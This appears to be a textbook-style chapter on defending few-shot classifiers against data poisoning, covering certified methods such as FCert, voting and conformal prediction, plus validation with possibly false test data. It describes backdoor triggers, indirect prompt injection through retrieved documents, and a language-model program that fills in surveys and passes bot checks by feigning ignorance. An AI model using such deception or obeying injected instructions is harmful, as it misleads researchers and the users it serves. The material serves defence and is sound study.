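In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried to plant backdoors in few-shot classifiers. With five classes of five images each, most existing methods failed because the model learned either the trigger or the honest features but not both. Their own method first designs a small patch that moves an image's vector as far as possible from its normal position. It then makes invisible changes to every support image that move the attacker's chosen class towards the patch's vector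 and the other classes away from it.

With the patch added to a test image, a classifier with a fine-tuned final layer predicted the attacker's class 89% of the time, and a prototype classifier 60%. Without an attack, both rates were below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped six points for the fine-tuned classifier and eight for the prototype classifier. But the attacker had to know the extractor and alter all 25 support images, while the analyst's opponent controls only two of ten recordings.

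### A filter for altered images

Tan and colleagues proposed a way to detect support images that someone has altered pixel by pixel. Their filter checks one class at a time:

1. Set aside one of the five support images and use the other four as the class's support set.
2. Record the scores that the classifier gives the image set aside.
3. Pass the four images through a program that reconstructs each one approximately, keeping the features on which the classifier relies.
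4. Score the image again, using the reconstructed four.
5. Flag the class if the two sets of scores differ by more than a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images.

The filter works because carefully optimised changes are fragile. Reconstruction barely affects a clean image, but it disturbs the changes that made altered images resemble one another.

They tested it with two classifiers, two collections of photographs and two kinds of attack. In every combination, a randomly chosen poisoned class scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. A cruder version that checked only whether the predicted label was right sometimes did worse than guessing. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) also reports good detection on a prototype classifier and across different attack strengths.

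These figures come from an easier problem than the analyst's. In the 2020 tests, the attacker altered all five images of the target class and did not try to evade the filter. A heated decoy contains no optimised pixels, so reconstruction should change its vector no more than it changes an honest decoy's, and the filter would probably pass it.

### Deriving a certificate

FCert, Wang and colleagues' method, applies a trimmed mean to distances without looking for false samples. It then calculates how far a given number of false samples could have moved the result.

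For a new input and a class with K support samples, FCert measures the distance from the input's vector to each sample's vector and sorts the distances from smallest to largest:

d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_K

It drops the K′ smallest and the K′ largest and averages the K − 2K′ that remain:

R = (d_(K′+1) + … + d_(K−K′)) / (K − 2K′)

This is the class's *robust distance*, and FCert predicts the class with the smallest one. K′ can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down. For five samples the maximum is 2, which leaves only the median distance.

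Now suppose up to T samples in each class are false, where T is no larger than K′. To make the predicted class look as far away as possible, the attacker should take its T nearest samples and move them beyond the farthest one. Every honest sample then drops T places in the ranking, so FCert averages distances that were T places higher in the original list:

R_max = (d_(K′+1+T) + … + d_(K−K′+T)) / (K − 2K′)

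No other attack can do better. The attacker can have moved at most T of the i + T samples that were originally nearest. At least i of them are still where they were, so the i-th smallest distance in the new list can't exceed d_(i+T).

To make a rival class look as near as possible, the attacker does the reverse, and moves the T farthest samples closer than the nearest one:

R_min = (d_(K′+1−T) + … + d_(K−K′−T)) / (K − 2K′)

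If R_max for the predicted class is smaller than R_min for every other class, no choice of T false samples per class can change the prediction. The largest T that passes this test is the *certified poisoning size*, T*. If T exceeds K′, at least one false distance can remain after trimming, and the attacker can make R arbitrarily large.

For example, let the distances to the five samples of the predicted class be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with K′ = 2. The table compares them with two possible rivals:

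| False samples per class | Predicted class (1 to 5), at most | Rival at 6 to 10, at least | Rival at 4 to 8, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Against the rival at 6 to 10, the prediction holds with two false samples in each class, or four of the ten, because 5 is still less than 6. Against the rival at 4 to 8, it holds with one false sample per class, because 4 is less than 5, but not with two, because 5 is greater than 4.

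If the attacker can instead split a fixed total of falsified recordings among the classes, the analyst checks every possible split. With a total of two, the attacker could falsify two recordings in the predicted class, two in the rival class, or one in each. For the nearer rival, these give 5 against 6, 3 against 4, and 4 against 5. The prediction holds in all three cases, so here she doesn't need to assume that the attacker falsified at most one recording per class.

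### Why the bound is tight

Wang and colleagues also prove that their bound is *tight*, meaning that T* + 1 false samples can change the prediction or produce a tie. They show this by constructing an attack that needs only copies of samples already in the set.

If the rival class has samples at distances 4 to 8, the attacker can change the prediction by replacing two samples in each class. In the predicted class, it replaces the samples at 3 and 4 with copies of the one at 5, so the distances become 1, 2, 5, 5 and 5, with a median of 5. In the rival class, it replaces the samples at 5 and 6 with copies of the one at 4, so the distances become 4, 4, 4, 7 and 8, with a median of 4. The rival class now has the lower median and becomes the prediction. The analyst would notice exact copies, but slightly different recordings of the same objects would work as well.

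So no calculation could certify this prediction against two false samples per class without assuming more about the attacker. This result applies only to FCert's way of classifying, and another classifier trained on the same recordings may tolerate more false samples.

### Certificates for the analyst's recordings

The theorem covers changes an attacker could make to a clean support set, but the analyst's set may already contain false recordings. The argument also works in reverse. If the opponent replaced one recording in each class, the honest set differs from hers by one recording in each class, so a certificate for T = 1 computed on her set also covers the honest set. Swapping the labels of a decoy and a real vehicle also counts as one false sample in each class.

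Take the heat scores from the earlier examples, with 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 for the decoys and 9, 10, 10, 11 and 15 for the real vehicles, where the 9 among the decoys and the 15 are false. For an object that scores 8.5, the sorted distances are:

- to the real vehicles, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 6.5
- to the decoys, 0.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5

The median distance is 1.5 to the real vehicles and 4.5 to the decoys, so FCert labels the object real. With one false recording per class, the median distance to the real vehicles could be as high as 2.5 and to the decoys as low as 3.5, so the label would not change.

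An object that scores 7.5 is also labelled real, by 2.5 to 3.5, but one false recording per class could reverse those two numbers. The honest recordings would give the same label, but the analyst can't certify it because she doesn't know that the 9 is the false decoy. For all she knows, the 9 is genuine and the opponent planted the 3 in place of a decoy that scored 7.5.

With these ten recordings, she can certify the label "real" for any object that scores above 8 and "decoy" for any object that scores below 7. Labels for objects between 7 and 8 are uncertified, and she can send those objects to a person or wait for another observation. She can't certify any label for T = 3, because most of the recordings in each class would then be fake.

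Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three collections of photographs with CLIP and DINOv2, and on newsgroup posts with text extractors from Google and OpenAI. They measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which T* is at least T. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as prototype classifiers and linear probes. FCert's certified accuracy, which holds against every attack within the budget, was higher than the other classifiers' accuracy under one particular attack, based on feature collisions.

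In these tests, a larger K′ raised certified accuracy without noticeably lowering ordinary accuracy. The heat-score example would suggest a somewhat worse result, since the median of five readings is less precise than their mean. When an extractor separates the classes widely, a small loss of precision rarely changes which class is nearest, though it would matter more for a decoy designed to resemble a tank.

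### Splitting the data and voting

Another family of certificates doesn't depend on distances. *Deep partition aggregation* (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, splits the training set into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. One false sample can affect only the classifier trained on its part. If T parts contain false samples, the leading label can lose at most T votes and its rival can gain at most T, so the prediction can't change if the lead is more than 2T votes.

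The analyst could train five classifiers, one on each flight's recordings of one real vehicle and one decoy. If the opponent compromised two flights, a 5–0 vote becomes 3–2 at worst, so the label stands. A 4–1 vote withstands only one compromised flight. Splitting the data by flight is more sensible than splitting it at random, because a random split could put one flight's two false recordings in different parts and corrupt two votes instead of one.

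*Bagging* draws many random subsets of the training data, which may overlap, and takes a vote among classifiers trained on them. Small subsets are safer because fewer of them contain a false sample, but they give each classifier less to learn from. With ten recordings, the standard version can't certify a prediction against a total of two false samples, whatever the subset size. If each subset consists of two random draws, 36% of the subsets contain at least one of any two given recordings. A label needs more than 86% of the vote to keep its majority if all of those votes switch to the other label. But a quarter of the subsets contain only real vehicles and another quarter only decoys, and a classifier trained on one class always predicts that class, so neither label can get more than 75%. Larger subsets fail because they contain a false recording more often. She could fix this by always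 drawing one recording from each class.

The simplest vote is among the *nearest neighbours* of the new input. If the five nearest recordings all show real vehicles, two false recordings can replace at most two of them, leaving a majority of three.

Votes discard information about how close each decision was. A classifier that narrowly prefers "decoy" counts as much as one for which the object is clearly a decoy, while FCert uses the distances themselves. In tests with five classes of ten images each, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* compared the methods with a total of three false samples:

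| Certified accuracy with three false samples | Small photographs | Everyday objects | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 48% | 56% | 46% |
| DPA | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| FCert | 72% | 70% | 66% |

Each figure comes from about 50 test images, so one image changes it by about two percentage points. FCert's lead over DPA on everyday objects is two images. FCert clearly beats nearest neighbours, but the evidence that it beats DPA is weaker.

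Voting by flight can do better than FCert when recordings from the same flight have something in common. Suppose the five flights put the new object at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from their real vehicles, and at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 from their decoys, in that order, perhaps because the weather made everything look less alike on the later flights. Each flight's classifier then chooses "real", and the 5–0 vote gives the same result even if two flights are compromised. With these same distances, FCert could tolerate only one false sample per class, because it sorts the two classes separately and ignores which recordings came from the same flight.

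### Using the text of the label

LeFCert, the method that *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* introduces, adds a source of information that the attacker can't reach by falsifying samples. Extractors such as CLIP also turn text into vectors, and place a caption near the pictures it describes. LeFCert takes a phrase such as "a photo of a robin" for each class and gives the class the score

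R = D + λ · q · t

Here D is the trimmed sum of the distances from the new input to the class's samples, t is the distance from the new input to the phrase, q is the trimmed average distance from the class's samples to the phrase, and λ sets how much the text counts. The predicted class is again the one with the lowest score. False samples can't change t, but they can change D and q, so LeFCert bounds both the way FCert bounds its robust distance.

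On the same test images, the text made a large difference:

| Images | Method | No false samples | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Everyday objects | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Birds | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% |
| | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% |

The number of false samples is again the total across all five classes. With five false samples, certified accuracy is zero for both methods, because the attacker could put all five in the same class and control half of it.

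A larger test, with 100 new images per class but only one support set, gave similar results for photographs. With three false samples, LeFCert certified 96% of the small photographs and FCert 61%. But when sorting scientific papers by subject in a citation network, LeFCert certified 37% and FCert 31%. The benefit therefore depends on how informative the label text is. For the analyst, the text might be of little use or even misleading, since an image of a good inflatable tank should lie close to the phrase "a photo of a tank".

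The paper also offers a *collective* certificate, which covers many predictions at once. FCert certifies each input against its own worst attack, as if the opponent could choose new false samples for each one, although it has to choose a single set for all of them. Suppose ten of twenty objects would change label only if both false recordings were in the decoy class, and the other ten only if both were among the real vehicles. Separate certificates would cover none of the twenty, but a collective certificate guarantees that at least ten labels are unaffected, without identifying which ten. In the larger test, with four false samples, the collective certificate raised LeFCert's certified accuracy on everyday objects from 71% to 85%.

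Another variant goes beyond the limit of half a class by assuming that the attacker can make only tiny changes to each image. With seven false samples, it certified 48% of the images of everyday objects, while the methods without this assumption certified none. The variant does not help the analyst, because putting a heater in a decoy is not a tiny change.

### Examples and documents in a prompt

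People also do few-shot classification by putting labelled examples in a language model's prompt and asking it to label another case. The examples serve as the support set, although nothing is trained. Some systems use *retrieval*, which means they search a collection and add what they find to the prompt, so anyone who can add to the collection can influence the answer.

A false sample in a prototype classifier can only change some distances, but a false document in a prompt may contain an instruction that the model follows (an *indirect prompt injection*). The model may then ignore every other document when it answers. Trimming has no obvious equivalent inside a single prompt. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that defences designed for models that only turn inputs into outputs do not transfer cleanly to models that read outside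 data, use tools and take actions.

Splitting and voting can still work, because a false example affects only one vote, however the model reacts to it. The analyst could run the model five times, each time with the two recordings from one flight in the prompt, and count the answers. This can also work with five retrieved documents in five separate prompts, under two conditions. The opponent must not be able to supply several of the documents. Supplying several is easy for an opponent that can publish pages written to match the question. The separate runs must also have no access to tools, because voting on the answers can't undo an action the model has already taken while reading.

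The drawback is that each run uses only one document. One document may be enough for a question with a few possible answers, such as "real or decoy?". If the answer requires combining facts from several documents, each run may fail even when none of them is fake. Open-ended answers also make it necessary to decide which of five differently worded replies agree.

### Certified but wrong

All these certificates guarantee that a prediction would stay the same, not that it is right. If the opponent builds a new type of decoy that runs as hot as a tank and scores 10, the analyst's classifier will label it real, and she can certify that label for T = 1. This can happen even if none of her training recordings are fake, because her five decoys include nothing like the new type. The opponent may have kept it out of sight while her drones were collecting recordings. The certificate doesn't protect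 against this, because it only allows for recordings that the opponent replaced.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed T, which is as uncertain as any other budget. T* is still useful because she can calculate it without knowing the budget. To judge whether a label is reliable, she can ask whether the opponent could have falsified more than T* recordings, and try to answer that from flight plans and access logs.

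FCert also assumes that the new input is genuine. If the opponent cools a real tank until it scores 6, the classifier gives it a certified "decoy" label. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their method with certified defences against altered inputs, but leave that to future work.

They also assume that a trusted party trained the feature extractor. They say that known targeted attacks on extractor training can change the vectors of only a few chosen inputs, and that an untargeted attack would require control of the whole training set. A few changed vectors would have little effect on accuracy over thousands of images, but they should worry an analyst whose opponent cares about a single launcher. The opponent would need to change only that launcher's vector to make every distance in her certificate wrong.

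Finally, she can calculate T* for an object without knowing its correct label, but she needs correct labels to calculate certified accuracy. The labels in the experiments came from public photograph collections that nobody had tampered with. She would have to use her twenty test recordings, two of which may be false.

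## Validating a model when the test observations may be false too

The analyst held twenty recordings out of training to estimate her classifier's error rate, and the opponent may have falsified two of them. Even if all twenty were genuine, her estimate would be less precise than she might expect.

### Twenty honest tests

Suppose the classifier labels all twenty recordings correctly. A classifier that errs on one object in ten would also get a perfect score about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so she can't rule that error rate out. To find what she can rule out, she looks for the error rate p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

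(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

An analyst who always calculates a *95% upper bound* on the error rate will get a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of her validations. To bring the bound below 1%, she would need 299 test observations without a failure, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05.

If the classifier makes e errors in n tests, the *exact binomial bound* U(e, n) is the error rate p that solves

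Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to e

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the probability of making e errors or fewer. Three errors in twenty give an estimated error rate of 15% and a bound of 34.4%. The more familiar margin of error, which relies on a bell curve, is useless with so few tests. When there are no errors, it gives a margin of zero.

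The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the twenty recordings came from four flights, and the weather on each flight made the classifier either right or wrong about all of that flight's recordings, she would have only four independent tests. The bound on the error rate after a perfect score would then be 52.7%. The bound also covers only the average error. If ten of the twenty recordings show real vehicles, the bound on the share of real vehicles that the classifier misses is 25.9%.

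### Allowing for two false tests

Now suppose the score is perfect but two of the twenty tests may be false. If the false ones replaced recordings at random, eighteen honest tests remain, and the bound rises only slightly:

U(0, 18) = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) = 15.3%

If the opponent could choose which recordings to replace, it would have replaced the ones the classifier got wrong. The honest set might then have contained two errors, so the right bound is U(2, 20), or 28.3%.

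An agent inside the archive who has a copy of the classifier could choose this way. An opponent that stages scenes can't see her recordings, but it may know which of its vehicles look most like decoys. It can then remove a likely error by driving an ordinary tank past the drone instead of a launcher. So she should use the higher bound unless she has good reason to think the opponent couldn't predict her classifier's mistakes.

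The general procedure is:

1. Set the budget k for the test set from the opponent's access, as for the training set.
2. Count the errors, e, in all n tests.
3. Calculate U(e + k, n), or U(e, n − k) if the false tests fell at random.
4. Repeat for other plausible values of k.

Step 3 works because changing k recordings can hide at most k errors. The honest set therefore had at most e + k errors, and the bound rises with the number of errors.

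| Errors seen plus false tests allowed for | Bound from 20 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 10% | Tests needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 21.6% | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 28.3% | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 34.4% | 76 | 773 |

Allowing for two false tests roughly doubles the number she needs. But the last two columns hold k fixed as she adds tests. If the opponent controls a tenth of every batch, 600 tests could include 60 false ones, and the bound never falls below 10%.

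An adversary can also use false tests to make a good classifier look bad, perhaps so that the analyst discards it. If she sees three errors in twenty tests and allows for two of the tests being false, an honest set might have had anywhere from one to five errors. The 95% lower bound on the error rate, calculated from one error, is 0.3%, and the 95% upper bound, calculated from five, is 45.6%. If she knew that all twenty tests were honest, the bounds would be 4.2% and 34.4%.

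### Choosing the best of several models

People often train several models and keep the one that does best on the hold-out set. This overstates the winner's accuracy even when none of the data is false. If ten classifiers each have a true error rate of 13.9% and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40%. To allow for this, the analyst can divide the 5% by ten before calculating the bound, which raises the bound from 13.9% to 23.3%. With two false tests as well, the bound is 38.7%.

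False tests can also change which model scores higher. Suppose the opponent replaces a test recording that only classifier A got right with one that only classifier B gets right. This moves the difference between their scores by two, so two false tests can move it by four. If B still leads by five or more, it would also have led on the honest set. On twenty recordings, few pairs of reasonable classifiers differ by that much.

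*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* identifies a more serious problem, which arises even if the adversary does not alter the hold-out set. Hold-out testing relies on the models being independent of the test observations. Under nasty noise they may not be, because the adversary can tailor the false training samples to the test observations.

The paper proves that this can defeat model selection completely. Its proof uses an artificial learning method that usually returns a perfect model. With a small probability ε, the method instead searches its training data for a special input that encodes a list of other inputs, and returns a model that is right only about the inputs on that list. The adversary plants special inputs that list everything in the data set, including the hold-out set. A faulty model then gets a perfect score on the hold-out set, although it is wrong about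 at least 99% of cases in the field. The score can't be used to distinguish faulty models from sound ones, so the model she selects is faulty with a probability of about ε, the same as if she had trained only one. Training more models or holding out more recordings doesn't lower that probability.

Every label in this attack is correct. The method is contrived, and a nearest-average classifier on a heat score cannot store such a list. But a neural network with millions of parameters can memorise a lot, so the result is a reason for caution when she fine-tunes one.

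The binomial bound also fails in this example, because a faulty model makes no errors on the hold-out set. The bound is valid only if the adversary chose the false training samples without knowing the test recordings. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect the test recordings after the model is finished. The adversary can still falsify k of the new recordings, but the bound allows for that. Anyone choosing among ten models should finish all ten before collecting the test recordings.

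### Averaging instead of choosing

The repair in the paper uses no hold-out set:

1. Shuffle all the samples and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Train one model on each group.
3. For each new input, pick one of the models at random and use its answer.

The error rate of this combination is the average of the models' error rates, so a faulty model does limited damage. The adversary also can't get a faulty model favored by making it pass a test.

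The adversary might still try to ruin many of the groups together. The shuffle limits this because it spreads the false samples as if chance had decided separately how many each group receives. The paper shows that if the adversary could often make the groups bad as a whole, it could also have made a single group bad on average, and the original method would not have had the error rate that it was assumed to have. The average error of the combined models therefore exceeds the original method's expected error by more than a small margin only with probability δ. The number of groups required is proportional to

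ln(1/δ) / (margin)²

For a margin of ten percentage points and δ = 5%, this is about 300 groups if the constant is 1. Each group must also be large enough to train a model, so the analyst can't use the repair on ten recordings. She can still choose one learning method in advance, as the repair does, instead of using twenty doubtful tests to choose one.

### Dropping a few samples

A related check is to count how many samples an analyst would have to remove to reverse a conclusion. Suppose classifier A makes two errors on the twenty recordings and classifier B makes four, all on different recordings. If the analyst drops three of the recordings B got wrong, B has one error and A still has two, so the conclusion that A is better depends on three recordings.

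For a simple count of errors, she can work this out by hand. For most statistical analyses, there are far too many possible subsets to check. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, devised an approximation. They give every sample a weight of 1, calculate how fast the result changes as each weight decreases, and add up the largest effects in the direction that would reverse the conclusion. They then repeat the analysis without those samples to check that the conclusion changes.

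Broderick and colleagues found that several well-known results in economics depended on less than 1% of the data. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of more than 16,000 changed the estimated effect on profits from negative to positive. The original estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so this doesn't show that the study was wrong. They also found that this sensitivity depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise in the data, and that it doesn't disappear as the data set grows.

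The approximation can miss a fragile result. For example, if a line through the origin, y = bx, is fitted to nine points at (1, 1) and one at (10, −10), the best slope is −0.83. The approximation predicts that removing the distant point would change the slope to −0.68, but the slope would actually become +1. The prediction is wrong because the distant point pulls the line so close to itself that it seems to fit well. Refitting the line without that point exposes the error here, but refitting can't help if the approximation picks the wrong samples to remove.

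Several distant points can also hide one another's influence, because when any one is removed, the others keep the fitted line in place. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) showed in *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* that many of the proposed approximations fail on realistic arrangements of data, even for ordinary linear regression. A simple greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential sample and refits the model, passed their tests.

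In 2025, Huang, Shen and colleagues applied the idea to rankings of language models, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A *Bradley–Terry model* turns the votes into a score for each language model, so that the one with score a beats the one with score b with probability

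eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Removing two of about 57,000 votes from Chatbot Arena was enough to change the top-ranked model. On MT-Bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, changing it required removing about 3% of the votes. The top two models on Chatbot Arena had almost equal scores, so readers should have treated them as tied. Someone who wanted to advertise one of them as the best would have needed very few false votes.

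Dropping samples is the right check when the adversary may have *added* false ones. If removing k samples cannot reverse the conclusion, the honest samples support it, whichever k are false. When the adversary may have *replaced* honest samples, this check is too lenient because the originals are missing from the data. The analyst should then also allow for k missing samples that contradict the conclusion. For example, dropping two false recordings can only reduce A's lead of two errors to a tie, but restoring the honest recordings they replaced could put A behind.

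### Survey answers written by a language model

False observations are now cheap to produce in online surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) introduces a program that uses a language model to fill in questionnaires. The program answers as an invented person with a given age, education and set of opinions, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and writes in a style that suits the person's education.

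Survey companies use attention checks to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood's program passed 99.8% of standard checks in 6,000 trials. It also got past logic puzzles. Other questions are designed to catch machines by setting tasks that are easy for a machine but that few people can do, and the program got past these by pretending not to know the answer.

If honest people pass an attention check 95% of the time and the program passes 99.8% of the time, a pass has a human-to-program likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.998, or about 0.95. A pass is therefore slightly more likely from the program than from an honest person, and passing more checks of the same kind would strengthen the suspicion that the respondent is a program.

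Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false answers, at about five cents each, would have put the other candidate ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of two percentage points is 30 people, so 31 added answers for the trailing candidate reverse it.

The program could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and supply answers that confirmed it. This is worse for validation than random false answers, because researchers are less likely to question data that agree with their hypothesis. The study measures what such a program can do, but doesn't estimate how many real survey answers come from one. A pollster setting k would have to estimate that number from how the company recruits and pays its respondents.

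### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

The analyst may want to know how uncertain the classifier's prediction is for each object, instead of a single error rate. *Conformal prediction* gives every object a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and needs only a hold-out set, called the *calibration set*.

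Suppose she uses the medians of the two classes, 10 for real vehicles and 4 for decoys, and measures how badly a label fits an object by the distance between the object's heat score and that median. She calculates this misfit for each of the twenty held-out recordings, using its correct label, and sorts the results. For 90% coverage she takes the misfit at rank

0.9 · (20 + 1) = 18.9, rounded up to 19

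as her threshold. The prediction set for a new object contains every label whose misfit is no greater than the threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, an object that scores 8 gets the set {real}. An object that scores 7 gets an empty set, because it is 3 away from both medians. If the threshold is 3.5, it gets both labels.

The guarantee holds because the new object is equally likely to fall at any rank among the twenty-one, so it has a 19/21 (90.5%) chance of being among the nineteen that fit best. This assumes that the calibration recordings and the new object are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, and false recordings break that assumption.

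Li, Chen and colleagues described their 2024 paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, as the first study of poisoning attacks on the method. An attacker can raise or lower the threshold. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers organisations that pool their calibration results without sharing their data. Dishonest members can report very small misfits, which makes the sets miss the right answer too often, or very large ones, which makes the sets too wide to be useful.

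Two false recordings are enough to lower the coverage or make the predictions uninformative. If the opponent replaces the two worst-fitting recordings with two that fit perfectly, the recording at rank 17 moves up to rank 19, so coverage falls to 17/21, or 81%. If the opponent instead inserts two recordings with enormous misfits, they take ranks 19 and 20, and every object gets both labels.

She can protect the coverage by raising the threshold one rank for each false recording. For 90% coverage with two false recordings, she would need rank 21, but she has only twenty recordings. With 49 calibration recordings, she could use rank 47. Two perfect fits would then leave coverage at 45/50, or 90%, and two enormous misfits would take ranks 48 and 49, above the threshold. With twenty recordings, the best she can do against both attacks is rank 18, which guarantees coverage of 16/21, or 76%.

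### When chance picks the false calibration samples

The damage is different if chance determines which samples are false. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) studies models that predict a number, such as a vehicle's weight, with an interval around it. Each calibration sample has a probability δ of coming from a source that the adversary controls, and the interval is allowed to miss the true number in a share α of cases.

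In a large calibration set, the adversary can make the interval as long as one that covers a share

(1 − α) / (1 − δ)

of honest cases. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, this is 94.7%. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the interval is 18% longer than it should be. At δ = 9% it is 55% longer, and once δ reaches 10%, the adversary can make it as long as it likes. Zhang and colleagues prove that α is exactly the point at which this happens.

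When chance picks which samples are false, it is much harder for the adversary to make the interval too short than too wide. At δ = 9%, the worst the adversary can do is reduce coverage from 90% to 89%. Barber and others correct for this by aiming for a miss rate of α · (1 − δ), which here means 9.1% instead of 10%. Zhang and colleagues show that no smaller correction always works. Coverage is therefore easy to protect in this case, and the main risk is an interval too wide to be useful. When the adversary picks which samples are false, a 9% rate can cut coverage from 90% to about 81%.

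### Voting among prediction sets

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2025) defend against poisoning of both the training and the calibration data. They train a separate classifier on each part of the training data, as deep partition aggregation does, and score each label by the share of classifiers that vote for it. They also divide the calibration data into parts, compute a prediction set from each, and keep only the labels that appear in enough of the sets.

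Each set includes the right label with a probability of at least 90%, and the rule for combining six sets must preserve 90% coverage on clean data. Keeping only labels that appear in at least four sets excludes the right label at most 1.6% of the time. Requiring five could exclude it up to 11.4% of the time, which is more than the 10% allowed, so the rule requires four.

Each false calibration label can alter only one of the six sets. If two calibration labels are false, a label that appeared in all six sets will still be in at least four, so the attacker can't remove it. A label that appeared in one set or none can't reach four, so the attacker can't add it. Each part must also be big enough to give a threshold even if the attacker deletes recordings from it. For two changes and 90% coverage, this requires 11 recordings per part, or 66 in total. Replacing a whole recording counts as two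 changes, a deletion and an insertion, so protection against two replaced recordings would require more.

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 images for calibration and a target of 90% coverage:

| What the attacker can change | Average labels per set | Sets that provably lose no label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 calibration samples | 0.94 | over 93% |
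| 4 training samples | 3.18 | over 34% |
| 3 training and 3 calibration samples | 3.41 | over 31% |

Protecting against false calibration samples makes the prediction sets only slightly larger here. Protecting against false training samples enlarges them much more, because each of the 100 classifiers learns from only a hundredth of the data. The sets then contain more than three of the ten labels on average, and most of them have no guarantee. Four false samples out of 1,000 is a far lower rate than the analyst's two out of twenty.

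False training samples alone can't break the coverage guarantee unless the attacker knows the calibration set, because calibration measures the misfits of whatever model the training produced. Otherwise, they can only make the prediction sets larger or less useful. Scholten and Günnemann point out that an attacker who knows the calibration set can train the model to behave differently on it than on new cases. This is the same dependence that defeats hold-out selection, and collecting the calibration recordings after the model is finished prevents it here too.

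A later method, EnCP (Yang and others, 2026), also divides the data and takes a vote. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a defence against a limited number of false training or calibration samples.

### Which inputs are easy to poison?

Error rates and coverage are averages, and so is the usual measure of an attack. To test targeted poisoning, researchers choose target images at random, attack each one, and report the share of attacks that succeed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this average can hide.

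One experiment tested 900 attacks, each meant to make a classifier mistake one of 100 photographs of aeroplanes for one of nine other classes. Each attack made invisible changes to 1% of the training images and was repeated eight times. The average success rate was 79%, which is not typical of either the 59% of attacks that succeeded every time or the 17% that succeeded less than 40% of the time.

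To predict which images are vulnerable without running an attack, Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on clean data 100 times, each from a random starting point. They counted how often it labelled each image correctly throughout training, a measure they call *ergodic prediction accuracy*. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time for the aeroplane images with the highest scores and 94% of the time for those with the lowest.

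The classifier's confidence at the end of training didn't show which images were easier to attack. In one comparison, its average confidence was at least 99.8% for both groups of images, but attacks succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other. The difference between easy and hard targets grows as the attacker controls fewer of the training images. With 1% of them, attacks on photographs of dogs succeeded at least 96% of the time in both groups. With 0.1%, they succeeded on 66% of the easy targets and 26% of the hard ones.

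Some of the difference arises because the clean model already gave the label that the attacker wanted in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and target class. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs when they compared target classes, but included them in the 72,000 attacks of their first comparison. The measure is better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen images of one class, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another.

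The measure failed on a harder collection, with 200 classes and 500 training images in each. One attack succeeded on 66% of the images that should have been hard to poison and on 25% of those that should have been easy. Xu and colleagues think that 500 images per class were too few for the classifier to learn the classes well, and that this made it behave erratically during training. If so, an analyst with five recordings per class shouldn't rely on the measure.

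They advise people who evaluate attacks to report the success rate on the hardest targets, and advise defenders to give the easiest targets extra protection, such as manual inspection. Success on hard targets shows how powerful an attack is, but an opponent with one launcher to hide doesn't need a powerful attack if that launcher is an easy target.

The analyst can use the certified poisoning size of each prediction in place of the measure, since she can calculate it from ten recordings. She should report the classifier's performance separately for objects whose labels two false training recordings could change and for objects whose labels they couldn't. If all the launchers she knows of are in the first group, a low average error rate should not reassure her.

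## Testing for behaviour that appears only with a hidden trigger

Suppose the analyst's classifier has a backdoor whose trigger is three strips of reflective tape across a tank's turret, and it labels any tank with that tape "decoy". It can still label all twenty test recordings correctly, because none of them shows the tape, and testing it on twenty thousand recordings without tape wouldn't expose the backdoor either.

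### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

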